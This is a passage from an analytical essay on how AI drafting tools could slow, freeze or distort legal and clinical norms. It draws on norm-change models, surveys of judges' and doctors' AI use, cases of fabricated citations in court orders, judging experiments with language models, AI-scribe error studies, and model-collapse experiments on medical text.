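Take r = 0.1 and h = 0.6, and start with the new rule in 5 per cent of the corpus, so x = 0.05. Without AI, x is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105 after one year. The table follows two kinds of tool. A faithful tool uses the new rule exactly as often as the corpus does, so s(x) = x. A majority-favouring tool exaggerates whichever rule is more common, as drafting software does when it prefers probable wordings. For that tool,

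s(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

| Who drafts | x after 10 years | Years until x passes 0.5 | Where x settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.41 | 17 | 0.60 |
| Half AI, faithful | 0.27 | 34 | 0.60 |
| Half AI, majority-favouring | 0.23 | 54 | 0.75 |
| 80% AI, faithful | 0.15 | 85 | 0.60 |
| 80% AI, majority-favouring | 0.10 | never | 0.14 |

A faithful tool delays a change in the norm, but the norm still ends up where human judgment would have taken it. The tool's drafts repeat the current mixture, so only the human drafts move x towards 0.6. When AI writes half the documents, the change takes about twice as long, and when it writes 80 per cent, about five times as long.

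In the model, a clerk who copies the last judgment has the same effect as a faithful tool, so replacing only such clerks with software would change nothing, even if they were half of the court's drafters. The delay comes from losing drafters who thought about the rule for themselves. To predict the effect of AI, a court therefore needs to know whose work the AI has taken over, as well as how much.

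If the tool favours the majority and does half of the drafting, the new text-message rule ends up with more support in the corpus than among people who write for themselves. At x = 0.75 the tool uses the rule in 90 per cent of drafts and people use it in 60 per cent. The average is 75 per cent, so x stays there. This is distortion, but x takes more than 70 years to pass 0.6, and until then an observer would see only delay. In a field where half the documents in use were replaced each year, x would pass 0.6 in 14 years.

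When AI drafts 80 per cent of new documents, the same tool freezes the norm. Human drafters contribute 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the tool adds very little because the new rule is rare, and x stops at 0.14. Although 60 per cent of human drafters still favour the new rule, they write too few documents to make it common enough for the tool to pick up. With these numbers, freezing begins once AI drafts about two thirds of new documents. If 80 per cent of human drafters favoured the new rule, freezing would begin at about 78 per cent.

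The outcome also depends on when the court adopts the tool. When AI drafts 80 per cent, x falls towards 0.14 if it starts below about 0.47 and rises towards 0.91 if it starts above. Suppose the court wrote everything by hand at first. If it adopted the tool after ten years, with x at 0.41, the new rule would decline to 14 per cent of the corpus. If it waited until year 15, with x at 0.49, the new rule would climb to 91 per cent. This is severe path dependence, because the judges and their opinions are the same in both cases.

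The tool can also speed up change. If the court instructs it to use the new rule in every draft, s(x) is 1 whatever the corpus contains. With AI doing 80 per cent of the drafting, x reaches 0.62 after ten years, compared with 0.41 without AI. Faster change would be useful after an appeals court had settled the question. But if a vendor set the tool to use the new rule while judges were still divided, the vendor would be deciding the law.

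The model keeps h fixed, although experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that drafts can change their readers' views. It also gives every document equal weight, so it can't represent an appeals court changing the rule for everyone with one decision. And no one knows s(x) for the tools that courts use. A court could measure it for one rule by running the tool on closed files where either version of the rule could be used, while varying how many of the judgments available to the tool use the new one.

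### Where the comparison with model collapse breaks down

When a norm freezes, a common pattern displaces a rare one, as in model collapse. But the theory of model collapse treats the original data as a fixed truth, so any change from that data counts as error.

In law, the corpus partly determines what is correct. If an appeals court holds that notice must be written, that is the law, even if a drafting tool introduced the word "written". A later model that reproduces the rule is accurate by every test that compares it with current law. The objection has to be that no one with authority chose the rule for a reason, and measuring prediction error can't show that. Measuring distance from the old corpus can't show it either, because a court that sensibly adopted the text-message rule would also move away from that corpus.

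In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to comply with the law, and consider the extreme case in which AI also helps to write that law. They warn that this circular process could erode or distort the rule of law. One response they discuss is to limit AI's part in lawmaking and leave consequential decisions to people.

Patient outcomes provide an outside check on medical norms. If notes and guidelines keep recommending a drug that doesn't work, patients stay ill, which makes it harder for a feedback loop to sustain a harmful norm indefinitely. But the check works only where someone records outcomes and compares them. Suppose doctors habitually prescribe ten days of a medicine when five would do. The patients recover, so nothing in their notes suggests a problem, and AI drafts could preserve the habit for years until someone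 runs a trial of the shorter course. Technical standards get a similar check when parts don't fit or a machine breaks, but a merely unnecessary requirement can go unnoticed there too.

### When old human text holds back a new norm

Keeping old human text in the training data protects a model from collapse, but it can also make the model repeat a norm that the profession has abandoned. Suppose a court's judgments all require a letter for 20 years, then all follow the text-message rule for the next two. If the court issues the same number of judgments each year, the new rule appears in 2 out of every 22, or 9 per cent. A faithful tool trained on the whole archive would use the new rule in 9 per cent of its drafts, while a majority-favouring tool would use it in 1 per cent.

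If people wrote all the new judgments, the new rule would reach half of the archive after 20 years. If a faithful tool wrote half of them, and judges signed its drafts without correcting the rule, that would take about 60 years. The delay is longer than in the earlier model because each year's judgments are a smaller share of a growing archive.

Training only on the last two years of judgments would bring the court's tool up to date on text messages, but it would leave fewer examples of rare rules. An exception for tenants in hospital that comes up about once a year on average appears around 22 times in 22 years of judgments. In two years it appears about twice, and there is a 14 per cent chance that it doesn't appear at all, so the tool might miss the exception.

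A human lawyer avoids this dilemma by reading the old cases and knowing which parts a later court has overturned. Ordinary training on a pool of judgments doesn't mark those parts for the model. The model learns how often each wording occurs, and a superseded rule that judges repeated for 20 years occurs very often.

Kolt and colleagues observe that developers will have to keep updating both the legal texts that AI systems use and the tests of whether those systems comply with the law. They add that some ways of updating respond to new laws faster than others, and that changing a system's standing instructions can cost far less than retraining it. A court could therefore keep its whole archive in the training data and put the current notice rule in the tool's instructions. This works when someone has formally replaced a rule, but it is much harder when a norm is still shifting, because no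 one can yet write the instruction and a large archive outweighs the few recent judgments that show the shift.

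## Examining court decisions

How much of this is already happening depends on how many judgments begin as AI drafts. In a December 2025 survey by Northwestern University researchers, very few American federal judges said they drafted decisions with AI, though many used it for legal research.

### How many judges draft with AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed 502 judges chosen at random from a list of 1,738, and 112 replied. Of these, 61.6 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most of them monthly or less. LawNext reports that 30 per cent used AI for legal research, but only 1.8 per cent to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7 per cent to edit them.

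The 1.8 per cent represents two judges. With sampling error alone, the true share could be from about 0.2 to 6 per cent, or between four and roughly 110 of the judges on the list. Even an exact figure would not show what share of judgments AI drafted, because a judge who once had a chatbot draft a scheduling order counts the same as one who uses it for every opinion.

Judges may also under-report their use of AI. One wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations, and a judge who feels that way has little reason to admit to drafting with AI. Answers also varied with the wording of the question: 38.4 per cent said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, but 50.9 per cent said they didn't use AI when asked what they used it for. Some judges apparently don't think of an occasional search as using AI.

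Judges can report only the AI use they know about, and law clerks write many first drafts. One respondent was unsure whether anyone in chambers used AI. Another described a clerk who, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool out of curiosity to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy.

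The survey is least informative about appeals courts, whose decisions matter most for legal norms. Only six of the 51 appeals judges in the sample replied, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. The survey also left out state judges, who are the main customers for some of the new drafting tools.

The 30 per cent who use AI for research may affect the law more than the 1.8 per cent who draft with it. If a judge reads in a research tool's output that a tenant's notice about a leaking roof must be written, and types that sentence into the judgment by hand, the superfluous word "written" enters the corpus without any AI drafting. A detector would correctly classify the judgment as human-written.

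American federal judges mostly choose their own AI tools, whereas courts in Brazil and China supply systems such as ASSIS and FaXin. Logs from these systems should give a far more accurate count of AI drafts than a survey can. Courts that share a system are also at greater risk of sharing its mistakes, because an incorrect sentence about legal notice could reach every judge who asks about it.

Judges in Brazil and China face different pressures to accept a draft. In Brazil the pressure comes from workload, since a judge who issues the average 8.6 final rulings in an eight-hour day has about 56 minutes for each. In China it comes from FaXin's alerts to supervisors, which would raise the cost k in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model of overruling.

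### A fabricated order and its correction

Two American rulings from the summer of 2025 show that an AI error can reach the docket, a court's official record of a case. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion on 30 June that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July that blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Both judges withdrew their rulings after the parties pointed out errors.

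Judges Neals and Wingate explained themselves in letters that became public that October. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket. Both said an early draft had been posted to the docket by mistake before the usual review.

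If so, nobody reviewed the original orders, so they are not evidence that review fails. The correction of the Mississippi order is more troubling. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the first version named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the statute four phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers reported errors two days later, and the court replaced the order with a corrected version, also dated 20 July.

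The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals decision that does not exist. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. An invented case is about the easiest error to check for, yet this one remained after the court made corrections in response to a complaint about fabrications.

Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer while a case proceeds. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, vacated the injunction and ordered the case moved to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including the fabrications in the restraining order and what Smith considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.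 But it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law and which precedents to apply, Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

During the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard for any appeals court to establish, because a written opinion gives the reasons that support a result but doesn't record which of them persuaded the judge.

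### What an appeal misses

Unusual circumstances helped expose the Mississippi errors. The losing side was a state government, which could afford to appeal and whose lawyers knew who had sued it. Its lawyers had also attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Judge Wingate had removed that order from public view and refused to restore it, and Judge Smith wrote that the court was "lucky" to have the copy. Wingate said he had put a notice of the removal on the docket, but Smith wrote that the district court had replaced the order without explanation.

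An error in a legal rule would be much less likely to reach an appeals court. Suppose AI drafts of 1,000 judgments about repairs say that a tenant must give "written notice", when the law requires only "notice". In 950 of the cases the tenant sent a letter, so neither side has a reason to object. In the other 50 the tenant only telephoned, and loses as a result. If one in ten of those tenants appeals, the appeals court gets five chances to notice the extra word, and it may decide some of those cases on other grounds.

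If the court strikes out the word in one case, it corrects the law for every court below it, but the other 999 judgments still contain "written". Lawyers use services called citators to check whether a higher court has overturned a decision. The 999 judgments may carry no warning there, because none of them has been overturned. A model trained on the collection, or a search tool that retrieves from it, would draw on 999 judgments with the wrong rule and one with the right rule.

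Appeals therefore correct the law better than they correct the body of court decisions. They also work best on errors that harm someone who can afford to appeal.

Counts of fabricated citations are also biased towards errors that someone notices. Charlotin's database held more than 800 cases in January 2026, according to SoCal Appellate (2026), and now holds more than 2,000. The rise must partly reflect growing AI use, but judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes. Most entries concern litigants' filings, so the total can't be used to estimate how many judgments cite invented cases, let alone how many misstate a rule while citing a real case.

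Some judges have started writing for AI readers as well. Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026) describes a footnote by Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in Illinois, in a case where a lawyer appeared to read AI output aloud to answer questions in court. The article's author, law professor Eugene Volokh, doubts that anyone can yet tell whether such a note affects AI programs. If it does, court decisions could influence later AI drafts through the instructions they contain as well as the law.

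### How models decide cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how models would handle a case from start to finish by giving them the same case files that other researchers had given to real judges. The files came from an appeal in a war crimes case. A court had convicted a military commander of aiding another army's crimes, and the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that the commander directed the aid specifically towards those crimes.

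Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, wrote four versions of the file. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal, and the precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students took part. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each version, for 100 decisions in all.

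When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 98 per cent of runs and the judges upheld it in about 65 per cent of cases. The gap was widest for the sympathetic defendant, whose conviction the model upheld every time and the judges upheld only about 40 per cent of the time. The students were much closer to the model, at about 91 per cent. When the precedent pointed towards reversal, the model upheld the conviction 10 percentage points less often than the judges, a difference that could be due to chance.

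None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which gave ordinary legal arguments regardless of what had moved them. A corpus of judgments used to train a model therefore records how judges justified their decisions but omits some of what influenced them. GPT-4o did not decide like a federal judge even when prompted to behave like one. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have naively relied on judges' official account of their work, in which they follow the law and don't make it.

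War crimes appeals are rare, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a routine question that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt in a car accident, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

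Some judges had to apply a rule, which fixes the result once a stated fact is known. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Other judges had to apply a standard, which leaves more to judgment. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which side seemed more deserving, making eight versions.

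The judges followed the law in 52 per cent of cases, no better than chance. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed it in every run. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the more sympathetic side, whereas judges in the war crimes experiment did.

The judges' mistakes tended to go against the Kansas cap, which they applied in 31 per cent of cases although the law required it in 46 per cent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran think that many judges considered the cap unjust to a seriously injured person and found it easier to avoid where the law left more to their judgment.

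That complicates the comparison, because a judge who uses the discretion a standard allows hasn't necessarily made an error. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota law requires judges to choose the state where both people lived. The experiment also changed two things, because the states differ in both the fact they emphasise and the discretion they allow. Two hundred runs of GPT-5 show how consistent one model is, and are not comparable to the opinions of 200 judges with different careers and experiences.

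### Whether formalism would slow the law

Posner and Saran's experiments support Cyphert and colleagues' fear of a push towards formalism, at least in these two cases and when a model decides alone. It is less clear that formalism would slow legal change.

Judges who resist a rule can give other courts a reason to reconsider it. About 29 of the 61 judges in the accident experiment departed from the law as the researchers defined it, while GPT-5 never did. If AI drafted half of such decisions and judges signed the drafts unchanged, the share of decisions that depart from the law would fall from 48 to 24 per cent. Dislike of damages caps has also changed the law outside the experiment. Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind as unconstitutional.

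Those courts, however, rejected the caps openly, on constitutional grounds. A trial judge who avoids a cap by quietly choosing Nebraska law creates no new rule about caps, and a later reader of the decision may not notice that the judge was resisting one. A formalist model can draft an opinion that strikes down a cap if a lawyer makes the constitutional argument and a judge accepts it. Formalism would slow the law's development more if judges who rely on drafts stopped noticing unjust results and so never asked for such an opinion.

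Formalism could also help a new rule spread. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent it was given, while the judges often ruled contrary to theirs. If an appeals court ruled that a text message counts as notice, a drafting tool that retrieved the ruling would probably apply it at once, while some judges might take years to accept it. A formalist tool could therefore delay the first decision to accept text messages, then speed up other courts' adoption of the rule.

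I find GPT-5's handling of the standard more worrying than its adherence to the rule. In all 100 South Dakota runs, it chose the law of the state where both people lived. Legislators and courts use standards partly because they can't foresee every case. The law under a standard develops as judges weigh the circumstances differently and appeals courts compare the results. If every draft applies the standard the same way, appeals courts have less to compare. But the parties gain predictability, which many of them would prefer.

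GPT-4o may also be biased towards upholding decisions. When the precedent in the war crimes case called for reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 16 percentage points more often than the students did. The difference could be due to chance, but Posner and Saran suspect a general tendency to affirm. An appeals court that relied on a tool with this tendency would overturn fewer decisions, even when reversal was warranted.

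These tendencies can change when a court updates its software. In the accident experiment, some other models, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, although GPT-4o had seemed very formalist in the war crimes case. The newest reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed the law most closely. A court that replaced an older model with a newer one could start applying damages caps more strictly without any judge deciding that it should.

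None of this research has measured a change in legal doctrine. The Northwestern survey counted judges who use AI, Charlotin's database counts fabrications that someone caught, and the experiments had a model decide who should win under fixed law. The model also decided each case without a judge, whereas only 1.8 per cent of the surveyed judges said they used AI to make decisions.

### The case for AI-written opinions

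The same experiments provide the strongest practical argument for AI drafting. A passenger who can prove her injuries should not win or lose $500,000 depending on which judge gets the case, and with GPT-5 the result would not depend on the judge. An unlikeable defendant should not face worse odds on appeal than a likeable one. If a judge checks a sound draft and signs it, the parties may get a better decision than the judge would have reached alone.

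Judges who welcome AI tend to mention the time it saves. One respondent to the Northwestern survey called summarising trial transcripts and finding specific testimony "a huge time saver". Faster drafting could also let judges explain rulings that they would otherwise announce in a sentence or two. The losing party would then have reasons to examine and challenge, and the corpus of court decisions would contain more reasoning, which could be good or bad.

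Objections to AI-written opinions often begin with authorship, since the public expects a judge's words to be the judge's own. The law professor Lawrence Lessig questions that kind of objection in *Against AI-shaming* (2026), a defence of ordinary people who write with AI. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, Lessig points out that important people constantly have staff write for them and that everyone accepts it. Anyone who shames ordinary people for using AI should, for consistency, shame the powerful for using staff. On 4 December 2026 Lessig took up the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in a sequel, *Against AI-Shaming v2: Welcome Judges!*

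Comparing AI to staff is a good answer to the charge that judges who use AI drafts are being dishonest. American judges have signed opinions drafted by law clerks for generations. A reader who accepts that practice can't object to an AI draft merely because the judge didn't write the first version. The test should be whether the judge understood the reasoning, checked it and took responsibility for it.

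The comparison between drafting tools and law clerks works less well for their effects on legal norms. Judges hire different clerks, many of whom leave after a year or two, so one clerk's misunderstanding of notice affects a few dozen decisions at most. A drafting tool could repeat the same error in every court that uses it. Clerks also learn from drafting, and some become judges. One surveyed judge worried about students who no longer think and write for themselves, because "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030".

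Other critics object to what AI leaves out of judging. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents Nathalie Smuha's ideal of a good judge, which builds on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work and includes human virtues as well as legal knowledge. Someone who shares that ideal might see a perfect score in the accident experiment as a sign that the model had missed something. Posner and Saran write that if judges' departures from formal law help the law develop and help the public accept it, then a model's formalism endangers the rule of law.

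In a footnote to a February 2026 opinion, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit wrote that the public must not think federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026). Jones hinted that the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, might have used AI in the case, but conceded that this was uncertain. JetStream (2026), a technology company that advises on AI, objects that Rodriguez had finished his opinion before he gave the same evidence to an AI tool to compare the results.

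If JetStream's account is right, Rodriguez, a co-author of the Northwestern survey, used AI in a way that protects a judge's independence. A judge who has already written an opinion can learn from a model's version without starting from its reasoning. Public criticism of judges who discuss such comparisons could discourage others from making them, or at least from admitting it, which would make the next survey of judges less reliable.

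Judges also need somewhere to learn what a tool tends to do before they rely on it. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes a secure test environment, run by the judiciary, where judges could try the most advanced models. A court could use it to run the Kansas and Nebraska files through each new model and see whether the drafts treated the damages cap differently from the previous model's. The court could do the same with closed cases about notice, including some in which the tenant only sent a text message.

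## Examining clinical notes

Doctors report using AI for drafting far more often than federal judges do. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed doctors in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 30 per cent said they used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20 per cent in 2024. The share using it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

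Hospitals have also adopted AI scribes quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6 per cent of US hospitals using Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records, had adopted one by June 2025. The 1,744 adopters make up about 27 per cent of all US hospitals, but the study didn't count scribes in hospitals with other record systems. In a 2026 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), 68 per cent of health systems had AI note-taking.

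None of these figures measures the share of notes that AI drafted. The Epic study counted a hospital as an adopter even if its parent health system was still installing a scribe. Adoption was highest, at 73 per cent, in the quarter of hospitals where staff had the most work, compared with 62 per cent in the least busy quarter. Doctors in the busiest hospitals probably have the least time to check a draft.

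### How scribes and summarisers write into the record

An AI scribe records a consultation, turns the speech into text and uses a language model to arrange the content under the headings of a medical note. Many notes have four parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes or measures, the doctor's assessment, and the plan. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which then goes into the record.

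Some hospitals keep the AI draft as well as the final note. At the University of California, Irvine, the record system stored both versions of 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) used these pairs to find places where clinicians had replaced everyday words with medical terms.

An AI scribe interprets a conversation as well as transcribing it. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that it can therefore leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent content. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes Dutch-language drafts in which the stomach medicine pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care). Any doctor would catch that error, but the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" would be easier to overlook. It appeared in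 a cardiologist's draft after a patient had described their cancer treatment.

Summarisation tools work from the existing record. A European university hospital built an assistant that retrieves patient data, hospital documents and medical literature, using Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Yuksel (2025) reports that 1,028 people used it in the first five months of hospital-wide use. In the pilot, more than 70 per cent of interactions involved summarising, searching for information or drafting notes.

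AI scribes and summarisers together form a short feedback loop. If a scribe adds "lungs clear" to the note of a consultation in which nobody listened to the patient's chest, and the doctor signs the note, a colleague can read in an AI summary the next day that the patient's lungs were clear.

### What trials found in the notes

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits, then had 11 commercial AI scribes and a group of human clinicians write notes from the recordings. Some recordings included accents, background noise or masks. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. The human notes scored higher on every quality measured. The Hospitalist reports that in a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. UW Medicine (2026)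 lists thoroughness, organisation and usefulness among the scribes' weakest points.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported the opposite result from an outpatient trial. AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40, while clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. The comparison used only 18 pairs of notes, but its human notes came from ordinary clinical practice. The clinicians in the Veterans study were writing up recordings for an experiment and may have taken more care than busy doctors do.

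Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, which can be unreliable. *One note in three* cites a test in which two people rated each of 220 emergency notes, and their scores had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A gap of two or three points on 18 pairs therefore means little, though a gap of 23 points is harder to dismiss.

The length of notes has not changed consistently either. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study, found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters (roughly 6 per cent) shorter after adjustment for differences between patients. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study that found an increase. A shorter note may contain less padding or, as *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* warns, leave out something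 clinically relevant, so length alone is a poor measure of quality.

*One note in three* tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations, most of them recorded with actors or taken from existing research collections. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3 per cent contained at least one error that two AI models confirmed in a strict check. A doctor who reviewed 21 of the confirmed errors agreed with 20 of them.

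Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The draft still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. If clinicians signed enough notes like this, physical examinations would look far more common than they are.

The figure of one note in three depends heavily on how strict the checker is. When the researchers gave the same model more lenient instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 per cent. The notes were also unedited drafts, and the scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have prevented some errors. In a study by one scribe vendor, raters found invented content in 31 per cent of the AI notes, but also in 20 per cent of the notes that doctors wrote for the same consultations.

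A randomised trial of AI scribes gives firmer evidence on the time doctors spend writing notes than on the notes' content. HealthDay reports that researchers assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes relative to the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant amount. In the researchers' paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both, though they could only report the inaccuracies they noticed.

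### Copied notes before AI

Medical records contained repeated text long before AI scribes. In *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, Chen, Leung and Bajra place AI drafting in a series that includes dictation devices, templates and copy-and-paste. A template can insert normal examination findings with one click, and copying can keep a finding in the notes after it has stopped being true. Their warning that "activity that did not occur should not be carried over in a note" already applied to these older tools.

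Chen and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the number of purposes a note now serves, since it has to satisfy insurers, regulators and lawyers as well as remind the doctor what happened. They cite a systematic review by Colicchio and Cimino, which suggests that electronic notes often fail to show what clinicians think about a patient's problems or how they connect those problems to treatments and goals. If so, many notes already lacked part of what people fear losing to AI.

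Copying and AI drafting spread errors differently. A doctor who copies "lungs clear" through a five-day hospital stay may add four unsupported findings, all in one patient's record, and software can find them by searching for identical text. If an AI scribe added an unsupported "lungs clear" to 2 per cent of notes in a health system that produces a million notes a year, there would be 20,000 such findings, spread over thousands of patients and possibly worded in different ways. Shared templates are a closer precedent for AI drafting than copying is, because they too can put the same phrase into many doctors' notes.

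An AI scribe may improve on copying in one respect, because it drafts each note from a new conversation. A cough that has gone away can disappear from the note, whereas a copied note may keep it for weeks. A hospital that moved from heavy copying to AI scribes could therefore end up with more varied notes than before, so finding out whether scribes have made records more repetitive requires measuring repetition in the older notes too.

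### Retraining medical models on their own output

Retraining a model on AI drafts can change the tool doctors write with, which copying text never did. He, Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when models learn only from earlier models' medical text in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real records and used it to write synthetic ones. They then took the original model, before any medical training, trained it only on the synthetic records, and repeated the process through four generations. Because each generation started from the same original model, any decline came from the data and not from repeatedly retraining one model.

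One test used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model released in 2019, and 790 clinical notes from the public i2b2 collection. The table gives the results. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real notes, and is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each token.

| Text | Distinct medical terms | Lexical diversity | Perplexity on real notes |
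|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | 0.042 | 17 |
| Synthetic, generation 1 | 464 | 0.070 | 81 |
| Synthetic, generation 2 | 379 | 0.040 | 214 |
| Synthetic, generation 3 | 303 | 0.026 | 440 |
| Synthetic, generation 4 | 222 | 0.020 | 787 |

Almost half of the lost medical terms disappeared at the first step. Lexical diversity rose at the same step, so a hospital that monitored only that measure would have seen an improvement.

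The same thing happened on a larger scale with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, which He and colleagues trained on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The number of different words in its output more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, but much of the new vocabulary was unrelated to medicine. Terms that distinguish the types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, fell by 78.5 per cent.

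In chest X-ray reports written by GPT-2, the words "mass", "nodule" and "fracture" had disappeared from the researchers' sample by the fourth generation. A larger version of GPT-2 wrote discharge instructions from each patient's diagnoses and medicines. Useful instructions, such as when to take a medicine or come back, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words, while stock phrases such as "it was a pleasure" became more common.

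He and colleagues also tested a model that writes reports from images. Every generation of the model trained on the same 9,781 real chest X-rays, but from the second generation onwards the accompanying reports were synthetic. The share of unique reports among those the model wrote fell from 96.2 to 0.9 per cent. False reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings when the X-ray showed a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 per cent, so the growing danger came from omissions.

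Finally, two doctors edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation had written each one. There were four summaries for each of 25 patients, one from each generation. The "first generation" in this test had learned from real summaries, and the doctors still had to change 56.8 per cent of its text. They changed 65.4 per cent of the second generation's text and about 88 per cent in the last two.

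He and colleagues' starting point was high compared with Taylor and colleagues' pilot, in which doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words in a commercial scribe's notes. The two studies measured editing differently and covered different kinds of document, but He and colleagues clearly started with a much worse model than the scribes doctors use now. That model's decline from poor to useless is therefore weak evidence of how fast a good scribe would decline.

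### Conflicting figures in the X-ray results

Some numbers in the X-ray experiment contradict each other. In one passage, the model's detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82 to 30 per cent, but in another, the share of images in which it reports a pneumothorax rises from 34.2 to 95.2 per cent. The share of reports that call the image normal starts at 60 per cent in one place and 40.1 per cent in another, and ends at about 95 per cent in both. The overall safety score falls by 55 per cent in a figure caption and by 70 per cent in the main text. The scores given, 0.843 and 0.381, amount to a fall of 55 per cent.

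A model can't sensibly call 95 per cent of images normal and also find a collapsed lung in 95 per cent of them. The way that He and colleagues searched the reports may explain the contradiction. For the safety score, their software looked for the name of each condition and checked the preceding 30 characters for a negation. A routine sentence such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax" has 42 characters between "no" and "pneumothorax", so software of this kind would record a collapsed lung. The researchers don't offer this explanation, and treat the rise as a hallucination.

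The loss of variety doesn't depend on any of this, because counting identical reports requires no interpretation. The exact rates of missed disease are less trustworthy, so a hospital shouldn't use 40.3 per cent as a forecast.

### Real data, more data and filtering

He and colleagues then tried three ways of preventing the decline, again with GPT-2 and chest X-ray reports. They mixed fresh real reports into each generation's training data, increased the amount of synthetic data, or filtered what went into the mixture. The original model had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real reports. The next table shows perplexity after four generations.

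| Training data for each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports, rising from 10,000 to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic | 8.2 |
| 25% real, 75% synthetic, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real, 50% synthetic | 6.8 |
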